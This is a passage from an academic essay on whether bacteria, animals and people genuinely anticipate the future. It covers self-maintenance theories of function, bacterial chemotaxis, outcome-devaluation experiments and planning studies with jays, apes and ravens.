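Bickhard tries to explain this in steps, beginning with systems that would run down if nothing came in from outside. Some of them, such as a chemical bath that pumps keep refilling, depend entirely on outside help. A candle flame helps to maintain itself by keeping the temperature high enough for burning, and its heat creates a current of air that brings in oxygen and carries off waste. Bickhard calls such a system *self-maintenant*, and on his account an activity serves a function when it helps to keep the system going.

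Functions of this kind depend on what a part does now, so if a lion formed by chance, its heart would have a function from the first beat. They are also relative to a system. A parasite's heart, for example, serves the parasite and harms the host. In the same way, we can say that climbing works against an ant infected with liver flukes, and we don't need to know the ancestry of either animal to say so.

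The flame's activity keeps it going only while there is wax and the wind isn't too strong. Bickhard calls the conditions under which an activity succeeds its *dynamic presuppositions*. When the flame's presuppositions fail, it goes out, because it has no other activity to switch to. A bacterium can switch between swimming, which it does while the sugar around it is increasing, and tumbling, which it does when the sugar is decreasing. Each activity suits conditions that the other doesn't. Bickhard calls this switching *recursive* self-maintenance. It keeps the bacterium going through changes that would destroy a system with only one activity.

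Bickhard doesn't yet find representation in the bacterium, because its choice of action is simple triggering. An animal that could walk in many directions needs some internal state that indicates which interactions are open to it, so that it can select one. A frog that has just seen a small moving spot, for example, may be in a state indicating that it can flick out its tongue and eat. If the spot was a shadow, that indication is false. Bickhard locates representation in this possibility of error. This is also the first step that clearly counts as anticipation, since the frog's present state concerns how an interaction would go if the frog began it.

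Bickhard himself uses "anticipation" more broadly, though his argument about error supports only the narrower use. He ends by placing anticipation at the core of self-maintenance "at all levels", which would seem to include the bacterium and perhaps even the flame.

On his account, the content of an indication is its dynamic presuppositions. The tongue-flick may succeed only if there is a fly in a certain place, but nothing in the frog has to stand for the fly or the place. The frog represents only that it is in a tongue-flicking and eating situation. Representing a more familiar object takes a web of such indications. A child with a toy block can look at one side, or turn the block and look at another. When the block is in the toy box, she can still do this if she opens the box first. If somebody burns the block, none of these interactions is possible any longer.

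### Errors that a system can find for itself

Millikan's theory can answer Bickhard's complaint that correspondence leaves no room for false representations. His stronger complaint is that correspondence gives a system no way to discover its own errors. Suppose that a frog's visual state represents a fly because flies usually cause it. To find out that the state is false this time, the frog would have to compare it with what is really there, but it has access to what is there only through more states of the same sort. Only an observer with a better view could make the comparison.

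He also denies that content could originate in correspondence, because a code passes on content that its users already have. In Morse code, for example, three dots stand for the letter S only for someone who already knows the dots, the letter and the rule that connects them.

An indication about an interaction avoids the difficulty because the frog can act on it. If the frog flicks out its tongue and the interaction doesn't go as indicated, the mismatch is between two of the frog's own states, so the frog can detect it without knowing what was really out there. Bickhard calls this system-detectable error. He seems right that animals couldn't learn from their mistakes without it, but his claim that no other model in the literature addresses the problem seems too strong. A predictive model of Rosen's kind can store its prediction until the outcome arrives and then compare the two. A weather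 station could do this every morning with the previous day's forecast.

The view that self-maintenance matters to anticipation is most plausible for systems that both maintain themselves and detect their own errors, where the result of comparing a forecast with the outcome changes an activity the system needs in order to continue. A weather station can detect errors in its forecasts, but it does not maintain itself and loses nothing when a forecast is wrong. A flame maintains itself and may go out at any moment, but it makes no forecasts and so has no errors to detect.

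### What a swimming bacterium can find out

Bacterial *chemotaxis*, movement guided by chemicals, is the standard example of such a combination. *E. coli* swims by rotating long filaments called flagella. When they all turn one way, they form a bundle and push the cell forward for about a second. When some of them reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a new and largely random direction. The cell can't steer, but it tumbles less often while the sugar around it is increasing, so its runs towards sugar last longer.

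In 1972, Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed that the related bacterium *Salmonella* compares concentrations over time. They suddenly raised the concentration of an attractive chemical by the same amount everywhere. No direction was better than any other, yet the cells swam smoothly for a while, as if they were all heading towards food. Later experiments on *E. coli* suggested that the cell compares roughly the last second with the three seconds before it. If the concentration rises steadily by *r* each second, the average for the last second is the concentration half a second ago, and the average for the earlier period is the concentration two and a half seconds ago, so the difference is 2*r*. In a rich but even solution the difference is zero, and the cell tumbles at its usual rate.

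The bacterium's cue is the recent rise in sugar concentration, its response is a longer run, and the later event is arrival in richer surroundings. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, count this as basic biological anticipation. They follow Rosen in requiring a predictive model, but allow the model to be an inherited automatism, with no awareness or explicit representation. On their account, the bacterium distinguishes what is good for it from what is bad, and an expected outcome influences what it does now. It can also be wrong, because outside the laboratory there isn't always food at the top of a sugar gradient.

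It is less clear that the bacterium can find this out. In 1969, the American biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can hardly use as food and ignores others that it uses readily. An observer can see that a cell gains little food by swimming towards a chemical it can hardly use. But the cell's machinery for comparing concentrations registers only that the concentration is rising, and nothing in it counts as a failure.

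*E. coli* has another receptor, Aer, that responds to changes in the cell's own energy metabolism. A cell whose energy supply drops as it swims tends to tumble and change direction, which comes closer to detecting that its current direction isn't beneficial. But the cell would presumably respond in the same way to any drop in energy, whether or not it had been swimming towards something. The later drift back towards aerobic metabolism among the cells in the warm, well-aired vessel may likewise have been a simple reaction to the oxygen around them.

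A better sign that an error counts for the system would be a change in how the system responds to the cue next time. On Bickhard's account, a primitive kind of learning begins when failure destabilises the process that led to it and success leaves the process stable. If repeated warmings without any fall in oxygen made an individual cell prepare less at the next warming, the cell would have changed because its earlier preparations failed.

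Jaeger and colleagues claim that every living system can improve a bad model by monitoring its errors, but their own example of a bacterium doesn't support this. They attribute the bacterium's ability to tell good from bad to trial and error over countless generations, a process in which, as von Glasersfeld argued, the organisms themselves learn nothing. So their account, which was supposed to find direction in the cell's present organisation, still derives part of it from the history of selection.

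### Registering danger before it is fatal

In 2002, Andreas Weber and Francisco Varela combined Jonas's ideas with the theory of *autopoiesis*, Maturana and Varela's word for the circular organisation through which living systems produce themselves. They hoped to show that self-production alone gives even a single cell purposes and a point of view.

Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, accepted the aim but found a gap in the argument. A system either produces itself or it doesn't. By that standard, a well-fed cell and a starving one are doing equally well until the starving one disintegrates, and there is no reason more sugar should be better than less. Self-production alone therefore cannot account for stress, fatigue or illness.

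Di Paolo filled the gap with *adaptivity*. An adaptive system distinguishes changes that move it towards the limit of its viability from changes that move it away, and it acts to turn back before reaching the limit.

Suppose a cell has 10 units of stored energy, uses 1 unit a minute and dies when the store is empty. A cell that merely produces itself carries on unchanged for ten minutes and then dies. An adaptive cell might start to search for food when its store has fallen to 4 units and is still falling. If it finds food three minutes later, it has 1 unit left. The direction of change matters as well as the level, because a cell with 4 units that is gaining energy does not need to search.

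The adaptive cell begins its search before starvation, which would kill it. If the search succeeds, the cell does not starve. The search therefore benefits the cell only if it would otherwise have starved, whereas the low-oxygen response of *E. coli* benefits the bacterium only if oxygen actually falls.

A sceptic can still say that the cell just reacts to a low store of energy. A robot vacuum cleaner does the same when it returns to its dock on a low battery, so Di Paolo would have to add that the vacuum cleaner, unlike the cell, doesn't fall apart if it fails to get there. Anticipation therefore seems to require both adaptivity and self-production.

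Adaptivity also fits some cases of anticipation much better than others. A shortage of energy brings a cell closer to its limit, so a cell that registers the shortage is registering the danger. A temperature of 37 °C doesn't endanger *E. coli*, and neither does low oxygen, since the bacterium can live without oxygen. Preparing for the gut probably keeps the cell further from its limit, but the cell can prepare early because warmth is linked to low oxygen, and adaptivity doesn't explain that link.

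### Why a wildfire does not prepare its fuel

A wildfire heats and dries the vegetation ahead of it, so leaves and branches catch more easily when the flames arrive. This drying helps the fire keep burning later. If self-maintenance were enough for anticipation, we would have to say that the fire prepares its fuel, and few people would accept that except as a figure of speech.

Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich (2017) give a stricter account of the kind of self-maintenance that makes a system purposive. They start from the idea of a *constraint*, something that channels a process without being used up by it, as an enzyme does when it speeds up a reaction. Constraints don't last for ever, so something has to repair or replace them. A system has *organisational closure* when each of its constraints depends on others in the system for its upkeep and helps to maintain others. In a cell, enzymes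 make the fatty molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps in the materials from which the cell makes new enzymes. Since the activity of such a system helps to produce the conditions of its own existence, Mossio and Bich take those conditions to be its goal.

Closure doesn't make the cell independent of its surroundings. As Jaeger and colleagues explain, rebuilding constraints takes work, and the energy for it has to come from outside. They exclude candle flames and hurricanes partly because these use up their source of energy as fast as possible, while organisms look for new sources or store energy as fat. But peat fires can smoulder for months, and nobody would credit them with foresight for that. A better reason to exclude the wildfire is that it doesn't behave differently when the fuel ahead is about to run out. It heats a bare road in the same way as a forest. A hurricane heading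 for cold water doesn't change course to stay over warm water either.

That reason comes from Bickhard's switching and Di Paolo's adaptivity more than from closure. A cell could maintain its enzymes and membrane as Mossio and Bich describe and still do nothing until its food ran out. Closure may explain how a system can have a goal of its own, but the system would need more than closure in order to anticipate.

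### Why Jaeger and colleagues exclude algorithms

Jaeger and colleagues attribute anticipation to every organism and deny it to algorithms and machines, which they call "purely reactive" even when these simulate future operations. "Purely reactive" must mean more than responding to what has already been received, because the bacterium does that too. It also can't mean that somebody or something fixed the response in advance, since Jaeger and colleagues describe the bacterium's responses as inherited habits with very little flexibility.

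Their real objection is that a machine's task comes from outside, while an organism's most basic goal, to keep itself alive, comes from its own organisation. They add that a system has no reason to act unless it can cease to exist or at least be damaged. This is Jonas's distinction again, and the objection depends on whether machines must lack a stake in their own survival. It doesn't show that machines make no predictions.

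However, they also count economies, which aren't organisms, as anticipatory, because people act on models of how the economy works. If someone found a reliable way to predict the stock market, for example, the market would soon behave differently. But we could just as well say that the people in an economy anticipate and that the economy changes as a result, which would keep anticipation restricted to organisms.

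### Why staying in existence should set the standard

The view relies on the idea that a system does well when it keeps going and badly when it doesn't. Bauer (2007), in *Normativity without Artifice*, believes there are real norms in nature but takes seriously the suspicion that survival isn't one of them. The Moon's gravity, unlike its magnetic field, explains the tides, but nobody thinks the gravity is there for the sake of the tides. Likewise, some lines of organisms die out and others don't, and it isn't obvious that the survivors have met any standard. He quotes the American psychologist William James, who wrote in 1890 that survival can enter a purely physical description only as "an hypothesis made by an onlooker about the future".

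Bauer raises the problem for theories based on selection, but it applies equally to a single cell, because we can describe how the cell's activity keeps it in existence without supposing that it ought to exist. Bickhard correctly points out that whether a system keeps going or runs down makes a large causal difference. This separates his functions from those that depend only on the past, but it doesn't show that a system that runs down has failed at anything. Whether a landslide reaches a village also makes a large causal difference, and a landslide that stops short hasn't failed at anything.

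A more promising reply is that survival has a special place among the cell's many effects, whatever an observer happens to be interested in, because a cell that stops maintaining itself will soon have no other effects. The reply is stronger if the cell also corrects itself, since Bauer regards a supposed norm without targeted correction as counterfeit. An adaptive cell that turns back from starvation does seem to make such corrections, while a candle flame makes none. This makes adaptivity a better basis for norms than mere persistence, though James could still ask why turning back is *good*.

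Jonas answered more boldly that there is no teleology without inwardness, and that "life can only be known by life". In his view, we understand what need is because we are living things that have needs, and we recognise it in other organisms. Hverven and Netland (2021), in *Projection or encounter?*, reconstruct several of his arguments. One is that natural science excluded purposes as a matter of method and so never proved that there are none. Another is that evolution makes it implausible that only humans act for purposes.

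The argument from evolution is a good reason to doubt that purpose began with us, but it doesn't show that purpose goes back to the first cell, since eyes also evolved from ancestors that had none. Jonas's appeal to our own experience is also awkward for anyone who wants a purely biological account. *Naturalized Teleology* (2023) describes him as grounding the reality of teleology in phenomenology, the study of experience as we live through it, rather than in scientific explanation. Critics worry that this projects human concerns onto other organisms. Dieci (2025), in *The Most Inescapable Perspective*, accepts much of this description and defends the approach, arguing that biology can't do without a fundamental anthropomorphism. He may be right about how biologists come to understand organisms. But whether the bacterium itself has a purpose can't depend on how we come to understand it, because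 its purpose would then depend on an observer again.

Perhaps anticipation doesn't require anything as strong as Jonas's concern, only that a response can be mistaken. Even so, it is unclear whether the warmed *E. coli* anticipate on the self-maintenance view. By a graded standard, the cells in the well-aired vessel probably did worse than they could have, but we still don't know what they were wrong about. In Bickhard's terms, the response presupposes whatever would make it helpful to give up aerobic respiration. Low oxygen would do that, but so might a poison that blocks aerobic respiration, and we seem to need the cell's ancestry again to choose between them.

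### Anticipations that do nothing for survival

Many preparations that animals make don't help them stay alive. Pacific salmon stop feeding when they return to fresh water, use up their reserves on the journey upstream and die soon after they spawn. Defenders of the view sometimes answer that reproduction maintains an organisation that parents and offspring share. But then the self-maintaining system is a series of salmon, not the single fish that swims upstream and is supposed to be anticipating something.

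Human cases are even harder for this view to explain. A woman who makes a will is preparing for a time when she won't exist, so what happens then can't contribute to her self-maintenance. The will may not benefit her descendants either, since she may leave everything to a cats' home. Yet few cases of genuine anticipation are clearer.

Nahas thinks that theories based on self-maintaining organisation explain how purposes can be physically real, but take too narrow a view of what those purposes can be. He prefers to say that an agent pursues a way of life, made up of many goal-directed activities that fit together over its life cycle. This suits the salmon well, since returning to spawn is part of how salmon live, and it could perhaps cover the will too. But Nahas acknowledges that the ecological account of agency he builds on risks leaving it unclear which systems it applies to, a question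 self-maintenance was supposed to settle.

The best response is probably to weaken the view. Perhaps only a self-maintaining system can anticipate in its own right, but not everything it anticipates has to bear on its survival. A living woman has needs and can care about things, and once she can do that, she can care about cats that will outlive her. This position is reasonable and keeps Jonas's contrast between her and the torpedo, but it explains at most why she can anticipate at all. Her metabolism doesn't make the will about what happens after her death. The obvious explanation is that she has thought about what will happen then and has acted on that thought.

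## The view that anticipation requires representing a future outcome

On the most demanding view, a system genuinely anticipates only if it represents a future outcome and acts as it does because of that representation, as a person does when making a will.

The British philosopher Andrew Woodfield developed a version of this view in his 1976 book *Teleology*. He argued that a goal is fundamentally something that somebody wants. When a person does *B* in order to get *G*, she wants *G*, believes that *B* will help bring it about, and does *B* for that reason. Woodfield allowed that we also speak of goals in machines and simple organisms, but he thought this extended the basic idea and made sense only if something inside them works rather like a desire.

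This view deals with both of Scheffler's difficulties. A cat can want a mouse when there is no mouse. If it wants a mouse, its crouching is for a mouse rather than a bird, even though the crouching would look the same either way.

Other views also allow for anticipation of events that never happen, since a predictive model can be wrong and, on Millikan's account, an inherited state can be false. The view that anticipation requires representing a future outcome better explains the pursuit of outcomes that no one has ever achieved. For example, an alchemist's idea of gold explains why he heats lead, which a history of success cannot explain because no one has ever made gold this way.

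The view also lets us distinguish planning from a well-timed reflex. A squash player blinks as the ball flies towards her face, and she may also have put on goggles before the match. Both responses protect her eyes because they come before the impact, but she wore the goggles because she had thought about an injury. If her opponent had cancelled, she would have left them in her bag.

However, the view doesn't explain what makes a representation about the future. If we say that the cat's crouching is about a mouse because its desire is about a mouse, we still have to explain what makes the desire about a mouse. So the view probably has to be combined with an account based on models, selection or self-maintenance, to which it adds a condition on what the representation has to do.

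### How much of a thought this takes

The philosopher Fred Adams thinks cognition requires concepts. In 2018, he criticised biologists who attribute cognition to bacteria and plants, and illustrated the requirement with a person in a warming room. The average energy of the air's molecules rises with the temperature, so her senses can't register one without the other. But she can think that the room is getting warmer without thinking about molecules.

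The bacterium seems to lack this sort of selectivity. Warming usually accompanies arrival in a gut, low oxygen and acid, and the cell's internal state carries information about all of them. A thinker, by contrast, can expect low oxygen without expecting acid. Adams holds that nothing inside a bacterium is true or false of the world outside it, so on his criterion the cell can't be wrong about oxygen.

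Matthew Sims, whose schema showed how a cell might carry a model, replied to Adams in 2021 that intentionality comes in degrees. At the weak end, processes inside an organism are directed at conditions that it hasn't met yet and that matter to its long-term stability. These processes always lead to behaviour. At the strong end are beliefs and desires, which an organism can have without acting on them, call up without a prompt from its surroundings, and check against its other beliefs. Sims sees no sharp boundary between the two and thinks the strong kind evolved from the weak kind.

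He measures the strength of intentionality by how far ahead it reaches, though he admits that this is only one measure among several. It seems a poor guide. One of his examples is a yeast that may start preparing for the loss of glucose as much as 3.8 hours in advance. A tennis player working out where a serve will land looks less than a second ahead, yet her expectation is surely more sophisticated. Her ability to have an expectation without acting on it, and to combine it with other things she knows, seems more important. These abilities may well have evolved gradually, but a cell with one fixed response doesn't have them even to a small degree.

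Adams and Sims also disagree partly about what the word "cognition" means. Sims points out that cognitive scientists study many abilities that need no concepts, such as catching a high ball. This is a fair point against Adams, but it doesn't show that a fielder, let alone a bacterium, represents anything in the future.

In *Making sense of animals*, Hurley takes a position between the two. She argues that animals can have reasons of their own for acting without having full conceptual abilities. An animal might reason well about its companions but be unable to apply the same reasoning to anything else. If she is right, someone who holds the demanding view needn't restrict anticipation to creatures that can reason about any subject. They would, however, need a test for anticipation that an animal without language could pass.

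### A belief test and a desire test

The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two such tests in 1990. In their view, we should explain an animal's act by its reasons only if the act depends on a belief about what it brings about and on a desire for that result. In the simplest case,

value of an act = chance that it brings the outcome × worth of the outcome

An experimenter can test for the belief by changing only the chance of the outcome, and for the desire by changing only the outcome's worth. An animal that acts from habit uses neither factor. It has only a stored tendency, built up by past rewards, to respond to what it perceives.

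*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a common form of the belief test. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets, and the experimenter then gives it pellets whether or not it presses. The pellets are as good as before, but pressing no longer makes any difference, and rats press less. This suggests they had learned that pressing produced pellets.

A harsher form is the *omission schedule*, in which the act cancels the reward. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food and therefore pecked at the signal. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the bird pecked. At first it pecked every time and got no food. Since the signal no longer led to food, the bird gradually lost interest and stopped pecking. The food then came back, which made the signal attractive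 again, so the bird resumed pecking and lost its food. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff had objected that an animal in such an experiment may still be rational. If approaching food sometimes works, the animal may reasonably go on believing that it works. As Heyes and Dickinson reply, the pigeon's cycle makes this hard to accept, because the bird started pecking again just after it had succeeded by not pecking.

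The pigeon seems to expect food when it sees the signal, but it doesn't grasp how its pecking affects the food. So the belief test requires more than expecting a later event. The animal must also act because of what it believes the act will bring about.

### Outcome devaluation step by step

Psychologists usually test for the desire by *outcome devaluation*, which makes an outcome less attractive without letting the animal perform the act that used to bring it. A typical experiment goes as follows:

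1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for pellets and to pull a chain for sugar solution.
2. Away from the lever and the chain, the experimenter lets the rat eat pellets until it wants no more of them. (In other experiments, the rat eats the pellets and then receives a drug that makes it ill.)
3. The rat goes back to the lever and the chain, but neither of them now delivers anything.
4. The experimenter compares how often it presses and how often it pulls.

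Suppose each act used to bring its food half the time and each food was worth 6 to the rat, so pressing and pulling were each worth 3. If pellets are now worth 0, pressing is worth 0 and pulling is still worth 3, so a rat that uses both the probability and the worth of each food should mostly pull the chain.

A rat that acts from habit should press as much as before, even though it would leave the food in the tray. Its tendency to press came from earlier rewards, and eating pellets somewhere else did nothing to weaken it. *The three principles of action* explains that such a rat keeps pressing because it doesn't evaluate the consequences.

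The lever must deliver nothing during the test. Otherwise a rat pressing out of habit could get a pellet it didn't want, press less the next time, and soon look like a rat that had thought ahead. For this reason, *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review, looks at the first opportunity to act after the devaluation. An animal that refrains even then can't have learned to do so from the act's new consequences.

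The same act can be goal-directed early in training and habitual later. The psychologist Christopher Adams reported in 1982 that rats that had earned 100 food rewards by pressing a lever pressed less after the food had lost its value, while rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as before.

Failing the test doesn't prove that an animal has no relevant desire. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of hungry rats that have learned to work for sugar solution. If the rats become thirsty instead of hungry, they work harder for a solution than for dry food only if they have already consumed both while thirsty. A rat without that experience doesn't yet know how valuable the solution is to a thirsty rat, and an experimenter who overlooked this would wrongly conclude that it acts from habit.

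The desire test is not enough by itself either, because animals also show less interest in a signal for food once the food has lost its value, even if they have never had to do anything to get it. Heyes and Dickinson therefore require an animal to pass both tests.

Passing the test does not show that an animal has more than associations. In *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, de Wit and Dickinson (2009) argue that associative theories can capture decisions that come from beliefs and desires. In one kind of theory, thinking of a goal calls to mind the act that achieved it before. In another, considering an act calls to mind its outcome. Both associations include a representation of the outcome, unlike a bare link between seeing a lever and pressing it.

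Heyes and Dickinson point out that evolution can make behaviour look rational wherever conditions are normal for the species. They therefore think we can identify an animal's reasons only by putting it where the normal connections no longer hold. This point also applies to the selectionist view. The well-aired vessel removed the normal connection for *E. coli*, and the cells responded to warmth as if they were in a gut.

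None of this shows that a rat thinks about the future. It needs to know that pressing brings pellets, but that knowledge isn't about any particular time, and the pellet usually arrives a moment after the press. To test whether animals act for a later time, researchers have had to introduce delays of hours.

### Jays that store food for breakfast

Western scrub-jays hide surplus food and come back for it later. In 2007, Caroline Raby and colleagues, including Dickinson, published an experiment that used this behaviour to test whether the birds could plan for the next morning. Over six days, eight jays each spent some mornings in a compartment with food from the start and others in a compartment where they had to wait two hours for it. On the sixth evening, each jay received whole pine nuts and, for the first time, could hide food in either compartment. *Bird Plans*, in Science News, reports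 that the birds could eat their fill first and that they put most of what they stored in the compartment where they had had to wait for food.

In a second experiment, one compartment offered peanuts in the mornings and the other offered kibble. When the jays could store both, they put more of each food in the compartment that had lacked it.

The single evening of storing was an important control because it gave the birds in Raby's experiments no chance to find their food again and learn which choices turned out well. Jays in some other studies had that chance, since they stored food several times and found it again in between. In one of these studies, the experimenters fed the birds one food until they were tired of it, though they would want it again later. The birds stored little of that food on the first trial and stored more only on later trials, after they had gone back to their stores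 once. Perhaps they remembered at that point what they had stored and learned to repeat the choice that had turned out well.

*Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) describes another explanation, called compensatory caching. Jays may tend to store a food where they haven't found much of it. They could do this without thinking about breakfast, and it would spread out their supplies so that a thief who found one store wouldn't get everything.

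Amodio and colleagues designed an experiment with Eurasian jays in which planning and compensatory caching should lead to different choices. They used three compartments in a three-day cycle, while food was present or absent in a two-day cycle. For one group of birds, the nine days went like this:

| Compartment | Days there | Food on those days |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | 1, 4, 7 | yes, no, yes |
| K2 | 2, 5, 8 | no, yes, no |
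| K3 | 3, 6, 9 | yes, no, yes |

If the pattern continued, the bird would be in K1 on day 10 and find no food there. A bird that planned for the next day should therefore store food in K1, while one that compensated for past shortages should store it in K2, where it had found food only once.

The jays showed neither planning nor compensatory caching. In the version of the experiment shown in the table, Amodio and colleagues calculated a probability of 0.72 that the birds favoured no compartment, 0.16 for compensatory caching, and only 0.002 for planning. However, only six birds completed the test, and each had one evening to store food. Their visits to the compartments lasted 15 minutes instead of two hours, so they may not have learned the pattern at all. They were also a different species from Raby's scrub-jays, so the result doesn't show that the scrub-jays were merely compensating. It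 does weaken the support that studies of one jay species seemed to give to studies of the other.

Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023), in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, address the question with a model of a food-storing bird. The model has variables for hunger, rules for storing and searching that rewards can adjust, and an associative memory of what the bird hid, where and when. Such models are useful because a verbal hypothesis such as "the bird plans for tomorrow" often does not specify what the bird should do in a new experiment.

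### Apes and ravens that save tools

Jays store food in the wild, so they may have evolved an ability that works only for storing food. Testing tool use avoids this problem in animals that don't normally use the tool.

In *Apes save tools for future use* (2006), Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call reported that bonobos and orangutans kept suitable tools for later more often than expected by chance. The apes first learned to use a tool to get a reward from an apparatus. Then, with the reward out of reach, they could choose from suitable and unsuitable tools before they had to leave the room. The experimenters removed everything the apes left behind. An hour later the apes could return, but they could get the reward only if they brought back a suitable tool. A second experiment had a delay of 14 hours, and in a third the apes couldn't see the apparatus when they chose.

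Mulcahy and Call used a control condition to test whether the apes kept the tool only because they associated it with rewards. They removed the task but still rewarded the apes for bringing back the tool. If the association were enough, the apes should have kept the tool even with no task to use it on. Science News' *Mental Leap* reported that two of the four apes in this condition never brought it back, and the other two seldom did.

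Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, gave similar tasks to five ravens. The birds learned to open a box by dropping a stone down a tube, and to trade a bottle cap with a human for food. In the stone task, they saw the baited box but had no stone, and the experimenters then took the box away. Later the birds could choose one item from a tray holding the stone and three useless objects. The experimenters returned the box after 15 minutes, or after 17 hours in another experiment. The trading task worked in the same way.

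In a further experiment, the tray also held a small treat that the raven could eat at once. If the raven took it, it gave up the chance of a better one 15 minutes later. National Geographic's *We Knew Ravens Are Smart. But Not This Smart* (2017) reports that the ravens chose the stone or the bottle cap over 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from choosing at random among the five items.

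### How a past reward can look like a plan

Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf soon objected that the ravens needn't have thought about the future. In training, the stone and the bottle cap had led to food and the other objects had not. A raven could have picked them because this had made them attractive, as money can be to someone who has no plans to spend it. Researchers in this field sometimes concede this possibility in their own studies. *Great apes can defer exchange* acknowledges that apes which saved an item for trading may have selected it just because it had often led to rewards.

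Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, showed that this explanation can work in detail. His model stores two kinds of number. One, *v*, is the estimated value of doing something in response to a stimulus. The other, *w*, is the value that a stimulus has gained through experience. Each time the animal does something and meets a new stimulus, the numbers change as follows:

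Δ*v* = 0.2 (*u*′ + *w*′ − *v*)

Δ*w* = 0.2 (*u*′ + *w*′ − *w*)

Here *u*′ is the inborn value of the new stimulus and *w*′ is its learned value.

A raven picks up a bottle cap, meets a human, hands over the cap and gets food with a value of 6. If the learned values (*w*) of the human and the cap both start at 0, the human's value rises to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 after one trade. The cap's value stays at 0 because the human had no value when the bird picked up the cap. On the second trade, the cap's value rises to 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24. Value moves back along the chain with each trade, and after 35 trades, the number used in training, both the cap and the act of taking it are worth nearly 6.

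In Lind's simulations, the small treat had a value of 2 and the cap had a value of 6. His rule makes an act more likely by a factor of *e* for each extra point of value, so the simulated raven chooses the cap about 55 times as often as the treat (e^(6−2)). It appears to show self-control, although it hasn't compared a treat now with a better one later. A delay of 17 hours doesn't matter much, since the model stores these values in long-term memory.

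When Lind removed *w* from the model, the simulated animals didn't learn to choose the useful objects and came to prefer the small treat. Studies that rule out only the simplest kind of associative learning therefore don't rule out the kind he describes.

The full model reproduced many of the results, including the ravens' higher scores. Lind attributes this difference partly to training, because the ravens had more practice and more time to learn that the other objects were useless. But the fit was worst for the apes' control condition, where the simulated animals brought the tool back more often than the real ones did. He suggests that a larger penalty for carrying the tool would reduce the gap, and he doubts that anyone can say what the result means. He may be right, but the poor fit is awkward for his explanation because Mulcahy and Call designed this condition to rule out such an explanation.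 The apes' results still seem slightly better evidence of planning than the ravens', although they come from very few animals.

Lind concludes only that we can't exclude associative learning as a complete explanation of these studies. He recommends tests without rewards, like the last stage of a devaluation experiment. His current model would presumably fail such a test. If a raven had gorged itself on the better treat overnight, the value of taking the bottle cap in the model would still be nearly 6 in the morning, and would fall only after the bird traded the cap again. A raven choosing for the sake of the treat should leave the cap on the tray the first time.

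Another good test would be to make more than one object rewarding in training and then change which one the bird would need. Past rewards would no longer favour one object, so the bird would have to use information about what was coming to choose correctly.

### A shopping list and a diary

Even an animal that passed these tests might not be thinking about the future. Christoph Hoerl and Teresa McCormack argued in 2019 for distinguishing two systems for dealing with time. *Temporal updating* maintains a model of the present. When the animal learns that something has changed, it changes the model and doesn't keep the old version. *Temporal reasoning* also represents other times, which lets someone think that one event happened before another, or that a shop will be closed on Sunday. Hoerl and McCormack think that human adults use both systems, while animals and very young children have only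 temporal updating.

The difference is like that between a shopping list and a diary. An up-to-date shopping list records what the house lacks now and leads its owner to buy milk before breakfast, but it has no entry for tomorrow morning. Raby's jays may have had something like the list. If a jay represented one compartment as a place without food, and tended to put food in such places, it could provide for the next morning without representing any morning at all. Similarly, a raven might represent an out-of-sight box that contains food and opens with a stone.

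Temporal updating can also explain some behaviour that looks like memory of a particular past event. In 1998, Nicola Clayton and Dickinson reported that scrub-jays which had hidden both worms and peanuts looked first for the worms after 4 hours, but for the peanuts after 124 hours, when the worms would have gone bad. The birds seemed to remember when they had hidden each food. Hoerl and McCormack can say instead that the jay's model of the present changed as time passed, from one in which the worms were good to one in which they were bad, without the bird thinking back to the day it hid them.

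This also affects the argument from memory to foresight. *Episodic memory in animals?*, a 2025 review, suggests that memories of particular episodes may be useful because they help an animal prepare for an uncertain future. If so, good evidence that jays have such memories would make it more likely that they can plan. But if updating explains how they find worms, we can't use that behaviour as evidence of foresight.

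Hoerl and McCormack's proposal risks becoming too flexible, because one can often redescribe a fact about tomorrow as a fact about the present. For example, "There will be no breakfast here" becomes "This is a place without breakfast." The redescription is harder when the order of events matters. In Amodio's experiment, no compartment was simply a place with food or without it, so a bird had to keep track of where it was in two cycles to know what came next. This makes the experiment a better test of thinking about time than Raby's, though unfortunately it was very small.

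### Comparing acts that may never happen

Andrew Corcoran, Giovanni Pezzulo and Jakob Hohwy proposed a different dividing line in 2020, based on whether an organism can detach itself from its present situation and model what would happen under alternative courses of action. Someone who considers driving to a meeting but takes the train to avoid sitting in traffic has represented an outcome that she then prevents. No account that ties directedness to events that usually follow can easily explain this, since her thought about driving was useful precisely because she didn't drive.

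Their requirement differs from Hoerl and McCormack's. A rat could compare what the lever brings with what the chain brings, and so model alternatives, without having any idea of tomorrow. A person could be certain that the Sun will rise tomorrow without comparing alternatives.

There is some evidence of such comparisons inside the brain. Certain cells in a rat's hippocampus are each active when the rat is in a particular place. In 2007, Adam Johnson and David Redish reported that when a rat paused at a fork in a maze, the cells for places ahead sometimes became active in sequence, first along one arm and then along the other, as if the rat were moving down each in turn. This is stronger than evidence from timing alone, because the rat hadn't gone down either arm yet. A stored preference for one arm wouldn't need to produce activity for both, although the activity covered only a short distance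 ahead and doesn't prove that the rat was weighing up the two outcomes.

Corcoran and colleagues propose that cognition begins with the ability to consider alternatives. They allow that simpler organisms can regulate themselves in advance of a change, using models that don't include alternatives. Their criterion therefore separates anticipating creatures that have cognition from those that don't.

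### Whether all anticipation has to be like this

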